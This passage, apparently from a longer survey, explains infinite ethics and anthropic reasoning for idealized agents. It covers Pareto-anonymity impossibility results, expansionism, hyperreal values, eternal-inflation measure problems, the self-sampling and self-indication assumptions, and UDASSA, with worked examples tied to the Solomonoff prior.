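It is hard to justify giving infinite worlds a probability of zero. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, notes that the widely accepted flat-lambda model of cosmology implies an infinite universe, with infinitely many instances of every small-scale event that physics allows. Bostrom regards such conclusions as tentative but thinks it would be unreasonable to assume that the universe is finite. The Solomonoff prior doesn't allow that assumption anyway, since a fairly short program can run a universe that keeps producing new inhabitants forever. (AIXI avoids paralysis because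 it counts only its own rewards, and their total has a limit.)

One response is that if nothing an agent does matters in an infinite world, it can choose whatever would be best in a finite one. But an agent that was 99.9 percent sure the universe was infinite would then base every decision on the 0.1 percent chance that it was finite, and would still think its acts made no difference in the world it almost certainly lived in. A good solution should explain why, even in an infinite world, feeding the hungry is better than starving them.

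### An improvement that leaves the same pattern

Suppose there is one person for every integer. In world A, everyone from person 0 upward is happy. In world B, everyone from person −1 upward is happy.

| Person | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | … | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| World B | … | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

Suppose worlds A and B contain the same people, one for each integer. In A, everyone numbered below 0 is unhappy and everyone else is happy. B is the same except that person −1 is happy too. B is better for person −1 and worse for nobody, so it is better by the Pareto principle. But we can also get B from A by giving everyone the life of the person one number higher. The two worlds are therefore equally good according to anonymity, the rule that it doesn't matter who has which life.

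With finitely many people, the two rules never conflict, because reshuffling lives can't benefit someone without harming someone else. With infinitely many, an agent has to give up at least one of them. If it keeps anonymity in full, it must be indifferent to making person −1 happy even when no one else is made worse off, which seems worse than caring about who has which life. Most economists who study the problem have kept Pareto and weakened anonymity. A weaker version, finite anonymity, requires indifference only when finitely many people trade places, so it doesn't apply to A and B, where everyone moves.

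### Rankings that nobody can write down

Economists usually discuss this problem as a choice between endless streams of utilities, with one utility for each future generation. In 1965 Peter Diamond proved that no complete and transitive ranking of these streams can be continuous and satisfy both Pareto and finite anonymity. Continuity means roughly that if one stream is better than another, it stays better when every utility changes by a small enough amount.

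Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, showed that dropping continuity isn't enough if the agent wants a utility function. No function that gives every stream a real number, with higher numbers for better streams, can satisfy both rules.

We can prove this using only two levels of utility, happy and unhappy. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 as $r_1,r_2,r_3,\ldots$ For each real number $z$ between 0 and 1, let $X_z$ be the world where person $n$ is happy exactly when $r_n<z$. Let $Y_z$ be the same world with one more happy person. By Pareto, $Y_z$ gets a higher number than $X_z$, which leaves a gap between them.

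For any larger $z'$, infinitely many people are happy in $X_{z'}$ but not in $X_z$. If the extra happy person in $Y_z$ is unhappy in $X_{z'}$, we can swap that person with one of these people, which makes no difference by finite anonymity. Everyone who is then happy in $Y_z$ is also happy in $X_{z'}$, along with infinitely many others, so $X_{z'}$ gets a higher number than $Y_z$. The gap for $z'$ therefore lies entirely above the gap for $z$. There is thus one gap for every real number between 0 and 1, and none of them overlap. But every gap contains a fraction, and there are only countably many fractions, so there can't be that many gaps.

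A utility function is possible under a weaker form of Pareto, in which a world is better if everyone in it is better off. For example, if utilities are 0, 1, 2 and so on, an agent can use the lowest utility in each world, which must rise if everyone's does. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, prove that for this rule and a related one, a suitable function exists exactly when the possible utilities contain no set ordered like the integers. The numbers between 0 and 1 contain such a set (…, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …), so the result rules out most ordinary scales of wellbeing. The weaker rule also doesn't require the agent to count helping only one person as an improvement.

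An agent could do without a utility function and just rank the worlds. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings satisfying Pareto and finite anonymity exist. Zame showed in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (2007) that these rankings are of little use, because nobody can explicitly describe one.

Zame's argument starts with two worlds in which fair coins decide whether each person is happy. Suppose a ranking gives a definite probability that the first world is better. Since swapping outcomes among finitely many people doesn't affect the ranking, a zero-one law implies that this probability is either 0 or 1. By symmetry, the second world is equally likely to be better, so both probabilities must be 0 and the worlds almost certainly tie. If we turn over one person's coin in the first world, the new world is just as random, so it too almost certainly ties with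 the second. The old and new versions of the first world should then tie with each other, but by Pareto one is better, which is a contradiction.

A complete ranking of this kind therefore can't give that event a definite probability. Mathematicians need the axiom of choice to prove that such a ranking exists. This axiom lets them make infinitely many choices at once without a rule for making them. Zame proves that if a formula defines a ranking, the standard axioms of set theory can't prove that the ranking satisfies both rules. Luc Lauwers reached a similar result by a different method. The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable too, but a formula defines it and a program can approximate it.

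Zame also concluded that almost all pairs of streams must tie under these rankings. In a correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen disprove this with a ranking under which almost no pairs tie. The mistake doesn't affect Zame's results about describing these rankings.

### Adding up over larger and larger regions

An incomplete ranking may be good enough if it covers the choices an agent faces. Suppose an agent can save either one person or five others, in a world with infinitely many people whom it can't affect. Both outcomes have infinite totals, but compared with saving the one, saving the five makes a difference of −1 for one person, +1 for each of five and 0 for everyone else. These differences sum to 4 in any order, so saving the five is better. Wilkinson calls this rule Additivity and finds that almost every proposal satisfies it.

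The rule gives no answer if infinitely many people gain and infinitely many lose. Bostrom's example is an immortal whose days are worth either 3, 2, 3, 2 and so on, or 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on. Both lives total 8 after three days, but from the fourth day onward the first always has the higher total, which is a good reason to prefer it.

In 1997 Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan generalized this idea to regions of space and time. Roughly, one world is better than another if we can expand any bounded region until it contains more value in the first world, and it still does after any further expansion. This rule also works if the immortal has always existed, because the first life has more value in any stretch of at least four days. Philosophers call this approach expansionism, and Frank Arntzenius and Wilkinson have proposed other versions of it.

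Expansionism doesn't rank two worlds if which one comes out better depends on the direction in which a region grows. Suppose that in one world everyone east of a town has a life worth 1 and everyone west of it has a life worth −1, while in another world everyone's life is worth 0. Regions that extend further east of the town than west have a higher total in the first world, and regions that extend further west have a higher total in the second.

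Expansionism can also rank a world higher when it is worse for everyone. Suppose person $n$ lives at place $n$ with a happiness of 1, for every positive whole number $n$. In a second world, the same people live twice as far apart, at places 2, 4, 6 and so on, and each has a happiness of 1.5, so everyone is better off. But the first $N$ places contain $N$ units of happiness in the first world and at most $0.75N$ in the second, so expansionism ranks the first world higher. An agent that followed it would pack people closer together even if this made them all less happy.

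Wilkinson (2020) explains in *Infinite aggregation* that an agent can accept the Pareto principle for people or for regions of space and time, but not for both. Wilkinson (2021) chooses regions, because choosing people leaves many realistic options incomparable. Being able to compare these options is a real advantage, but most people who care about adding up value do so because lives matter, and where people live seems irrelevant to how much their lives matter.

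### Using infinite numbers

Expansionist rules can rank worlds, but they can't measure how much better one world is than another. Hyperreal numbers, which include many different infinite numbers as well as infinitesimals, can do both. Bostrom gives each world the hyperreal number represented by the sequence of its running totals. If every day is worth 1, the running totals are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the world's value is the infinite number $\omega$. If every day is worth 2, the value is $2\omega$. If every day is worth 1 except for one day worth 3, the value is $\omega+2$.

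An agent can multiply these numbers by probabilities to calculate expected values. Suppose it can get $\omega+2$ for certain, or take a gamble that gives $\omega$ with probability $p$ and $\omega+3$ otherwise. The gamble has an expected value of $\omega+3(1-p)$. Both options include the same infinite part, so the agent only has to compare the finite parts, and the gamble is better when $p$ is less than 1/3.

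When two worlds' running totals keep overtaking each other, their hyperreal ranking can depend on which ultrafilter we choose. An ultrafilter is a rule for which infinite sets of positions in the list count as decisive. If the days in one world are worth 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1 and so on, its running totals repeat 1, −1, 0. Depending on the ultrafilter, this world is better than, worse than or as good as one where every day is worth 0. Ultrafilters of this kind also require the axiom of choice, so hyperreals don't avoid Zame's result.

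*Evaluating the Infinite* ranks two worlds only when every ultrafilter gives the same answer. This produces the same ranking as the older overtaking criterion, under which a world is better if its running total is ahead from some time onward. Unlike that criterion, the hyperreals also measure how much better one world is than another.

The value of a stream changes if the same events start later. For example, adding an empty first day to the stream 1, 2, 3, … gives 0, 1, 2, …, which is worth $\omega$ less. The paper defends this by pointing out that lowering the value of every day in the original stream by 1 would give the same new stream, and Pareto requires that change to be a loss.

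The dependence on where in space we start adding is harder to defend. In the example of the town, the total is always 0 if we start at the town and move outward equally in both directions. It soon settles at 20 if we start ten places to the east, and at −20 if we start ten places to the west. The paper acknowledges that the universe probably has no special place to start from and that relativity creates further difficulties.

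### Leaving worlds unranked

Amanda Askell argued in 2018 that we should expect some infinite worlds to be incomparable. She replaces anonymity with permutation invariance, which requires only that reshuffling the people in two worlds the same way doesn't change how the worlds compare. This is compatible with Pareto. In the table above, world B is better than A, and would still be better if we renumbered the people.

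*Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman, 2024) gives a short proof that Pareto and permutation invariance rule out a complete ranking. Suppose the even-numbered people are happy in one world and the odd-numbered people in another. Swapping each odd-numbered person with the next even-numbered one turns each world into the other. So if the first world were better than the second, the second would also be better than the first.

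They can't be equally good either. If they were, making person 2 unhappy in the first world would leave it worse than the second. But each world would still have infinitely many happy people, and no one would be happy in both, so another reshuffle would swap the two worlds and give the same contradiction. The worlds are therefore incomparable. In *Permutation-invariant social welfare orders are anonymous*, Goodman (2025) shows that any complete ranking that is permutation-invariant is also fully anonymous, which explains why no complete ranking can satisfy both permutation invariance and Pareto.

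The two rules limit how far we can reduce this incomparability. Goodman and Lederman prove that if people can only be happy or unhappy, no ranking that satisfies both rules can make more comparisons than we get by adding up the differences in any order, as in the rescue case. They prove the same for worlds that each contain finitely many levels of wellbeing, if we also assume that mixing two worlds, person by person, with the same third world doesn't reverse their order.

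This makes the agent's attitude easy to state, but it leaves many comparisons undecided. Suppose that in one world everyone is happy except every millionth person, and in another everyone is unhappy except every millionth person. Each world is better than the other for infinitely many people, so an agent that accepts the proof has to treat the two as incomparable. An expansionist agent can say that the first is better, as long as the people are spread evenly through space.

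### Giving some people less weight

An agent could instead give people different weights so that the total is finite. Bostrom considers giving events less value the farther they are from the agent, but agrees with the philosopher Derek Parfit that nobody should care less about people because they are farther away.

A related proposal weights people by the length of their descriptions. If finding person $n$ in the world takes $K(n)$ bits, that person gets a weight of $2^{-K(n)}$. The weights sum to at most one, for the same reason that program weights do. If every life is worth between −1 and 1, the weighted sum for any world also lies between −1 and 1, so expected utility converges under any prior. The agent can then compare the happy evens with the happy odds. It can also compare a world where 999,999 people in every million are happy with a world where only one in every million is.

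This solves the mathematical problem by giving up finite anonymity. Person 1,048,576 has a short description because the number is $2^{20}$. If that description is ten bits shorter than each of 1,000 other people's, the agent will help that one person rather than the 1,000 others, whose weights are each 1,024 times smaller. The weights also depend on the choice of universal machine. A machine that uses a single bit to describe one person makes that person count at least as much as everyone else together.

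As with expected utility, the sum can also diverge if the value of a life has no upper limit, for example if the value of the $n$th life is proportional to $n$.

### Choosing under uncertainty

A ranking of worlds isn't enough for an agent that doesn't know which world its act will produce. *On infinite ethics* describes gambles over infinite outcomes as a particularly hard part of the problem, and adds that a willingness to be reckless about infinities doesn't help much.

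Arntzenius, Bostrom and Christopher Meacham each proposed first calculating the expected value for each person or place, then comparing the results as if they were worlds. Suppose a coin toss will give everyone either 2 or 0, and the alternative is to give 1 to every second person and 0 to the rest. The toss has an expected value of 1 for everyone. It is at least as good for each person and better for those who would otherwise get 0, so the agent should choose it.

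Wilkinson objects with the case of an energy source that brings a short boom, followed by pollution that never entirely goes away. Divide all future people, in order, into groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Number the groups from 0, so that group $k$ has $2^k$ members. The boom comes during the life of group $k$ with probability $1/2^{k+1}$ and gives each member of the group 2 units. Earlier groups are unaffected, and each later group loses 1 unit in total, shared equally among its members. A person in group $k$ therefore has an expected gain of

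$$2\times\frac1{2^{k+1}}-\frac1{2^k}\left(1-\frac1{2^k}\right)=\frac1{4^k}$$

This is positive for everyone, so the rule recommends using the energy source. But no matter when the boom comes, it does a finite amount of good and the pollution does an infinite amount of harm, so the agent is certain to make the world worse. McGee's bets in the previous section similarly led to a sure loss, but here the agent makes a single choice, so an inability to stop can't explain the loss.

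Wilkinson instead adds up the differences between worlds before taking the expectation. Every possible outcome of using the energy source has a total of minus infinity compared with leaving it alone, so the agent leaves it alone. A second version of the rule can also handle some gambles where the differences are infinite. Suppose a coin toss gives everyone either 3 or 0, while the alternative gives people 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on for certain. Compared with the alternative, people gain 2, 3, 2, 3 and so on if the agent wins the toss, and lose 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on if it loses. The gain is more than twice the loss, so the agent should take the gamble even though neither amount has a finite total.

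Both versions require all the possible worlds to contain the same people or places, but a prior over all computable worlds includes universes with different inhabitants and even different kinds of space. An agent can partly avoid this problem by comparing its acts within each hypothesis, but even within one hypothesis, many acts change who will be born.

#### When the effects are finite

Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, argue that under many of the proposals, if an agent making an ordinary choice can affect only a finite part of an infinite universe, it can reason as if only that part existed. Suppose act A saves three more lives than act B if the universe is infinite, which has probability 0.9, and B saves five more than A if it is finite. The infinitely many other lives cancel out, so the expected difference is $0.9\times3-0.1\times5=2.2$ lives in favour of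 A.

This result is the most useful one here because it removes the original paralysis without requiring a complete ranking. Whether it applies depends on physics and on how the agent reasons about itself. According to relativity, nobody can influence anything that light from them could not reach. Wilkinson notes that under some theories, the region they can reach has a finite volume even though the universe is infinite.

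But an infinite universe would also contain infinitely many exact copies of the agent. If it treats its own choice as evidence of theirs, as some of the embedded agents described earlier would, even choosing between saving one person and saving five has infinite effects. For each copy, five people gain and one loses, so infinitely many people gain and infinitely many lose. Under Goodman and Lederman's ranking, the two options are incomparable. An expansionist agent would still save the five if the copies were spread evenly, because any large enough region would contain about five times as many gains as losses.

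#### When the effects might be infinite

Bostrom points out that the agent should give some probability to current physics being wrong. Tarsney and Wilkinson accept that improbable scenarios with infinite effects remain an unsolved problem.

When a ranking of infinite worlds is incomplete, a tiny probability of affecting infinitely many people can leave an agent unable to rank two acts that would otherwise be easy to compare. Suppose act A saves five lives for certain and act B saves none. There is also a one-in-a-billion chance that A will make all the even-numbered people in a distant universe happy and that B will make all the odd-numbered ones happy instead. If the agent calculates expected value person by person, A is better by a billionth for infinitely many people and worse by a billionth for infinitely many others. These differences have no total that holds regardless of the order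 in which they are added, so the agent can't compare the acts.

Hyperreals can rank such worlds, but they make the agent's choices reckless. Suppose that under one hypothesis, with a weight of $2^{-500}$, act A starts a process that creates one happy life every year forever. Under another, with a weight of $2^{-510}$, act B starts the same process. Across these two hypotheses, A's expected value exceeds B's by $(2^{-500}-2^{-510})\,\omega$, which is infinite, so the agent chooses A no matter how many lives are lost as a result in ordinary worlds. *Evaluating the Infinite* shows more generally that any positive real chance of $\omega$ beats even the St Petersburg gamble, whose expected value is a much smaller infinite number.

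Giving infinite worlds zero probability wouldn't restore ordinary expected values, either. If an agent is certain that the future is finite but thinks the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1 percent, the expected length of the future is still infinite. Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence plausibly supports a distribution that ordinary expected value theory and several of its extensions can't handle, although a stronger extension can.

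A prior over all computable worlds creates another difficulty for hyperreals because it contains infinitely many hypotheses with infinite effects. The agent would have to add infinitely many terms like the two above, and *Evaluating the Infinite* states that its method can't directly sum values that are themselves infinite. Hyperreals can therefore evaluate a gamble between a few infinite worlds, but they don't yet give expected values under a prior as broad as Solomonoff's.

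## How should an observer in an infinite universe weigh the places it might be?

An agent could know the whole history of its universe and still not know which person in that universe it is. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty. Suppose an agent wakes up in one of three identical rooms and knows that each contains a person with the same memories. Learning more about the building would not help it work out which room it is in, so it might give each room a probability of one third.

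Scientists need such probabilities too. Dorr and Arntzenius (2016) observe in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* that it seems bad for a theory if it implies that almost everyone who performs an experiment gets one result, and we get another. But in an infinite universe, infinitely many people may get each result, and "almost everyone" then has no clear meaning.

### The same rooms in two orders

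Suppose infinitely many people wake up in dark rooms. The odd-numbered rooms are red and the even-numbered ones are blue. If we list the rooms in numerical order, the share of red ones approaches 1/2. We could also list two red rooms, then one blue, then two more red:

$$1,3,2,5,7,4,9,11,6,\ldots$$

Every room still appears exactly once, but the share of red ones now approaches 2/3. *Eternal inflation and its implications* uses this reordering to show that a fraction of an infinite set depends on how we cut the set off. An agent would pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays \$1 if the agent's room is red using the first list, and up to 67 cents using the second. It can't avoid choosing between the lists by giving every room the same probability, because that is the infinite fair lottery again.

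*Against Self-Location* (2024) denies that rationality requires equal weights even in the finite case. That may be right, but an agent that has to bet still needs some weights.

### Choosing a clock for the multiverse

Cosmologists face this problem because of inflation, a period of extremely fast expansion in the early universe. In most models, inflation stops in some regions, which become "pocket universes" like ours, but continues elsewhere forever. In a simplified example, a region triples in size while inflation stops in a third of it. That leaves two inflating regions as large as the original, then four, then eight, and the number of pocket universes grows without end. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, stresses that no experiment has confirmed this picture, although it relies largely on well-tested physics.

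If it is true, everything that can happen happens infinitely often. Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues (2010), in *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end*, ask on what grounds we could still call winning the lottery unlikely when infinitely many people win it. This is the measure problem. The usual approach is to count events up to some time $t$ and then let $t$ grow:

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B}=\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{N_A(t)}{N_B(t)}$$

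Here $N_A(t)$ is the expected number of events of type $A$ before the cut-off. The clock now sets the order in which events are counted, as the list did before. But relativity has no unique clock, since observers can disagree about which of two distant pocket universes formed first.

#### The youngness paradox

The simplest choice is proper time, which is roughly the time on a clock that moves with the expanding space. A toy model in *Inflationary Models and Connections to Particle Physics* shows the problem with it. In step $n$, $2^n$ pocket universes form. Suppose each lasts ten steps and has one observer in each step. At any late cut-off, about 512 times as many observers have lived in the first step of a pocket universe as in the tenth, because so many pocket universes have only just formed. The probability of living in the tenth step is therefore 1/1,023. If we instead count the whole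 life of every pocket universe that formed before the cut-off, that probability is 1/10, even though both methods eventually include every observer.

In models of inflation, the number of pocket universes may grow by a factor of about $e^{10^{37}}$ every second, so almost all observers live in universes barely old enough to contain them. Any civilization in our visible universe would then be extraordinarily unlikely to be even one second more advanced than ours. Max Tegmark calculated that the chance of measuring a cosmic background temperature below 3 kelvin, as we do, would be $10^{-10^{56}}$.

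Observation therefore rules out this clock. The simplest fix, according to *Inflationary paradigm after Planck 2013* (2013), is to use scale-factor time, which advances as space expands. With this clock, the bias toward young universes is too weak to detect. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) reports that the measure problem remains unsolved but that most approaches lead to similar conclusions. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but physicists have already discarded cut-offs that gave absurd answers, so we should expect the remaining ones to agree on a good deal.

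### Can a cut-off predict the end of time?

Bousso and colleagues imagine observers who look at their watches at 1 o'clock and again at 2 o'clock. If the number of observers doubles every hour, then at any cut-off, however late, only half of those who have seen 1 o'clock have also seen 2 o'clock. So if probabilities are relative frequencies before the cut-off, there is a 50 percent chance that time will end before an observer at 1 o'clock reaches 2 o'clock, even though nothing in the local physics kills the observer.

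Under the more successful cut-offs, time is unlikely to end soon. Bousso and colleagues calculate a 50 percent chance that it will end within 3.7 billion years under one cut-off and 3.3 billion under another. They say that anyone who rejects the conclusion that time will end has to reject eternal inflation, the use of a purely geometric cut-off, or the identification of probabilities with relative frequencies.

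In *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (2011), Guth and Vanchurin reply that a cut-off is only a step in calculating a limit. Half the whole numbers up to $N$ can't be doubled without passing $N$, but every whole number can be doubled. In the same way, the multiverse continues past every cut-off, and nobody reaches the end. *Making predictions in the multiverse* (2011) treats it as a matter of judgment whether the strange prediction discredits geometric cut-offs.

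#### Betting on a nap

The dispute began with a puzzle in which a coin toss decides which of two people naps for a minute and which for an hour. If the multiverse grows ninefold in the 59 minutes between the two alarms, there are nine times as many awakenings from short naps as from long ones before any cut-off. So a person who wakes without a clock should be 90 percent sure of having had the short nap, even though the coin was fair.

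If time can end, this makes sense, because some of the long sleepers never wake up. Guth and Vanchurin explain it without assuming that time ends. The short sleepers appear earlier in the list of awakenings, and reordering an infinite list can change its frequencies, as it did for the red rooms.

They also work out fair bets for the sleeper. If the bet pays as soon as the sleeper wakes, it is fair to win \$1 after a short nap and lose \$9 after a long one. If it pays just after the hour is up, whichever nap the sleeper took, the fair odds are even. The experimenter, who is awake throughout, sees half of all sleepers take the short nap, so taking the other side of the first bet gives the experimenter an even chance of losing \$1 after a minute or winning \$9 after an hour. That looks very profitable unless money in a bank would grow ninefold in those 59 minutes.

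An agent that adopts a cut-off therefore discounts the future at the rate at which the multiverse grows. With scale-factor time, the discount is roughly one part in five billion per year, which would hardly affect any decision. With proper time, the discount is so steep that the agent would prefer a cent now to any fortune it could have a second later.

### Does existing favour larger worlds?

The cut-offs compare places within one multiverse, but an agent may also be unsure how many people its world contains. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, one person wakes up in a room, and if it lands tails, ten people wake up in ten identical rooms. What probability should an agent who wakes up in such a room give to heads?

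Under the self-sampling assumption, the observer should reason as if it was picked at random from its reference class, the group of people it counts itself as belonging to. It was sure to find itself in a room whichever way the coin landed, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Under the self-indication assumption, it should also treat its own existence as evidence for worlds with more people, since these are more likely to contain any particular person. Tails has ten times as many people, so it gets ten times the weight, and the probability of heads falls to 1/11.

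The self-sampling assumption leads to the doomsday argument. About 120 billion people have lived so far. Suppose humanity will either end after 200 billion people or continue to 200 trillion, and the agent initially finds these equally likely. A randomly chosen person is a thousand times more likely to have the agent's place in the order of births if the total is 200 billion. The agent should therefore be about 99.9 percent sure that humanity will end early. The self-indication assumption cancels this shift exactly, because it first makes the larger population a thousand times more likely. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that every other view has to accept the doomsday argument and some stranger conclusions.

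*Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2026) defends counting observers. At each instant, it gives equal weight to all observers in the same subjective state, and it argues that this maximizes the expected fraction of observers who predict correctly if the theory is true. It also weights each possible universe by the number of such observers in it, much as the self-indication assumption does. The paper leaves the measure problem aside, so its method applies to an infinite universe only after somebody has chosen a measure.

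#### Growth without limit

A drawback of the self-indication assumption is that it favors universes with more observers. In Bostrom's example, two theories fit the data equally well, but one predicts a universe a trillion times larger, with a trillion times as many observers. Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between them. A presumptuous philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because under the assumption the larger universe is already a trillion times more likely.

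*Is Many Likelier than Few?* points out that a theory with infinitely many observers then becomes infinitely more likely than any finite one. Before looking at the sky, the agent would be certain that the universe was infinite, and no observation could change its mind. It also couldn't say which infinite universe it was in, since the ratio of two infinite populations is undefined.

Excluding infinite populations doesn't solve this. A forum comment, *If we are using Solomonoff induction, won’t the expected population be infinite?*, considers the hypothesis that the population is $2^n$ with probability $2^{-n}$. The Solomonoff prior gives this hypothesis positive weight, so the expected population is infinite, like the expected payout of the St Petersburg gamble. An agent that multiplies each probability by the population therefore can't normalize the resulting weights. If it used them anyway,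 it would bet at any odds that the population was larger than whatever number someone named.

*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* defends the presumptuous philosopher but suggests a possible way out, which is to make a theory less probable in proportion to the size of the universe it predicts. This penalty cancels the weight the theory gains for predicting more observers, but it does the same in the doomsday case. If the agent starts by treating the larger human population as a thousand times less likely, it will again expect humanity to end early.

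Under another proposal, full non-indexical conditioning, the agent considers only whether somebody with exactly its memories exists, not how many such people there are. Suppose each region of space has a one-in-a-million chance of containing such a person. A universe with 1,000 regions has about a 0.1 percent chance of containing at least one, and a universe with ten million regions is almost certain to. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* notes that the preference for larger universes levels off once such a person is almost certain to exist. Learning levels off too, because if two theories both predict a universe so vast that every possible set of memories belongs to somebody, the agent can't use its own memories to determine which theory is true.

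### Weighting places by description length

In the late 1990s, Wei Dai proposed a different answer on a mailing list, and the computer scientist Hal Finney later developed it. It goes by the name UDASSA, for "universal distribution" (another name for the Solomonoff prior) and "absolute self-selection assumption". Each observer moment, meaning one observer at one brief time, gets a weight that depends on how many bits it takes to describe its world and then find that moment:

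$$w=2^{-K(\text{world})}\times 2^{-K(\text{place}\mid\text{world})}$$

An agent with the Solomonoff prior has arguably made this choice already, because the bridge rules in its hypotheses add to their length.

Suppose 300 bits describe a world with an endless row of identical rooms, each with one occupant. A simple prefix-free code for room numbers uses 1 bit for room 1, 3 bits each for rooms 2 and 3, 5 bits each for rooms 4 to 7, and so on. The occupant of room 1 then has a weight of $2^{-301}$ and the occupant of room 5 a weight of $2^{-305}$. Relative to the world's own weight of $2^{-300}$, the rooms add up to

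$$\frac12+2\times\frac18+4\times\frac1{32}+\cdots=\frac12+\frac14+\frac18+\cdots=1$$

The agent therefore has a proper probability for every room, with no cut-off, and little reason to prefer crowded worlds. If another 300-bit world contained only the first 1,023 of these rooms, its total weight would be 1,023/1,024 of the infinite world's. The presumptuous philosopher would therefore need the experiment to decide between a crowded world and a sparser one.

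In the coin example, let the single room be room 1 and the ten rooms be rooms 1 to 10. The three rules then give different prices for a ticket that pays \$1 on heads:

| Rule | Heads : tails | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1 : 1 | 50 cents |
| Self-indication | 1 : 10 | 9 cents |
| UDASSA, with this code | 64 : 115 | 36 cents |

If the experimenters repeat the experiment many times and everyone buys a ticket, one ticket in eleven pays out. Only buyers who follow the self-indication assumption break even.

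The price also depends on how the agent treats its copies. Suppose it assumes its choice decides what everyone in its position does, and it adds up their winnings. Even if it gives heads a probability of 1/2, it will pay only 9 cents, because it weighs ten lost stakes on tails against one prize on heads. If it also follows the self-indication assumption, it will pay only about 1 cent, because it counts the ten people twice, once in the probability of tails and once in the total. An agent that could choose a policy for everyone before the toss would choose 9 cents.

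### What happens when some places count for more?

Unequal weights have an appeal besides their use in handling infinity. Long after the stars have burned out, the tiny temperature of expanding space would occasionally produce a Boltzmann brain, which is a brain formed by chance with false memories of a normal life. Janssen explains that an ever-expanding universe would contain a few ordinary observers near its beginning and an unlimited number of Boltzmann brains later.

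*Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) considers only finite populations and shows that the problem arises there too. If a cosmology implies that most people with the agent's evidence are Boltzmann brains, an agent that weights them all equally can't believe both that the cosmology is true and that it is itself an ordinary person. It can still plan as if it were ordinary, for the same reason that an agent can ignore simulations that are about to end. UDASSA might help, since an early observer may be much easier to locate than a brain somewhere in an immense future.

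However, Dogramaci and colleagues find that giving deceived observers less weight conflicts with trusting a fair coin. On Monday there is one undeceived observer. That observer dies, and someone tosses a fair coin. Heads produces a deceived observer on Tuesday, and tails produces an undeceived one. Suppose a deceived observer gets a tenth of the weight of an undeceived one in the same world. If heads and tails are equally likely on Monday, the Monday and Tuesday observers have weights of 1 and 0.1 with heads, and 1 and 1 with tails. An agent that doesn't know which of these observers it is then gives heads a probability of 1.1/3.1, or about 35 percent, even though each outcome produces the same number of people. If we instead scaled the weights so that heads and tails had equal totals, an agent that knew it was Monday would be about 65 percent sure that a fair coin nobody had tossed yet would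 land heads.

UDASSA has the same trouble with anything that makes a place easier to describe. Finding "the person beside the largest statue" might take 20 fewer bits than finding an ordinary person with the same experiences, which would give the person beside the statue about a million times the weight. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million lottery ticket, and its friends agree to carry it to the statue in its sleep if it wins. When it wakes, before opening its eyes, it should be about 51 percent sure under UDASSA that it has won. It would then accept an even bet that it had won, and out of a million agents with the same policy, about 999,999 would lose.

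Defenders can reply that the shortest program probably doesn't use statues or room numbers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts this but thinks it makes things worse, because we then have almost no idea what UDASSA implies. If ten people stand in a row, with room numbers that increase from left to right and hats that get larger from right to left, their weights depend on whether the shortest program finds people by number, by hat or by something nobody has thought of. The weights also depend on the choice of universal machine. Carlsmith also doubts that the shortest program must describe a world first and then a place in it, since the same bits might do both.

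Paul Christiano has defended UDASSA with the case of a mind that runs on a computer two atoms thick. If someone splits the computer into two layers, each runs the same mind. It is hard to say when one mind becomes two, but under UDASSA the split changes nothing important, because the thick computer already contained two places to find the mind. This argument assumes that the shortest programs find minds by locating atoms. It also implies that a simulated agent should pay to move to a thicker computer, although it would never notice the difference.

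Some supporters treat the weights as measures of how much they care about each observer, not as probabilities. This avoids the claim that a statue makes anyone more likely to be standing next to it. But it means caring less about someone's suffering because they are hard to locate, an objection that also applied to description-length weights for infinite worlds. Carlsmith concludes that the Solomonoff prior may still be a good model of ideal reasoning, but advises against basing important decisions on UDASSA where it conflicts with common sense. Dai has since abandoned the idea.

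## Do these problems affect agents that can be built?

Any agent that can be built has finite memory and limited time to decide. Under those limits, some of the problems in the earlier sections disappear, others become milder, and the dependence on a programming language gets worse.

Suppose a machine considers only programs of exactly 1,000 bits and runs each for at most a trillion steps. Every expected utility is then a finite sum. The machine can give all $2^{1000}$ programs the same weight, so the fair lottery is no longer a problem, although someone still has to choose the program length. No probability has to be left unassigned either, because the machine can detect which programs haven't answered by the step limit, and the designer can decide what to do with their weight.

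A finite sum can still depend almost entirely on one term. If one of these programs describes a world where the agent's choice saves $10^{400}$ lives, it adds about $10^{99}$ lives to the expected value. *Pascal's Mugging* points out that the mugger's offer involves no infinite utilities, so a finite agent has to deal with it too. Infinite worlds also remain, because short programs can describe them. The deadline removes programs that must simulate a whole civilization before printing anything, but it leaves faster programs that might have goals of their own.

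### Approximations that may never agree

The philosopher Sven Neth has pointed out a conflict between the answers that defenders of the Solomonoff prior give to two common objections. One objection is that the prior depends on the choice of universal machine, and defenders answer that all Solomonoff priors converge on the same predictions with enough data. When critics object that nobody can compute the prior, defenders answer that a computer can approximate it. These answers conflict because two approximations may never converge.

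Solomonoff priors converge because none of them gives probability zero to anything that another allows. But by the argument in the opening section, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and a different computable prior may allow that sequence.

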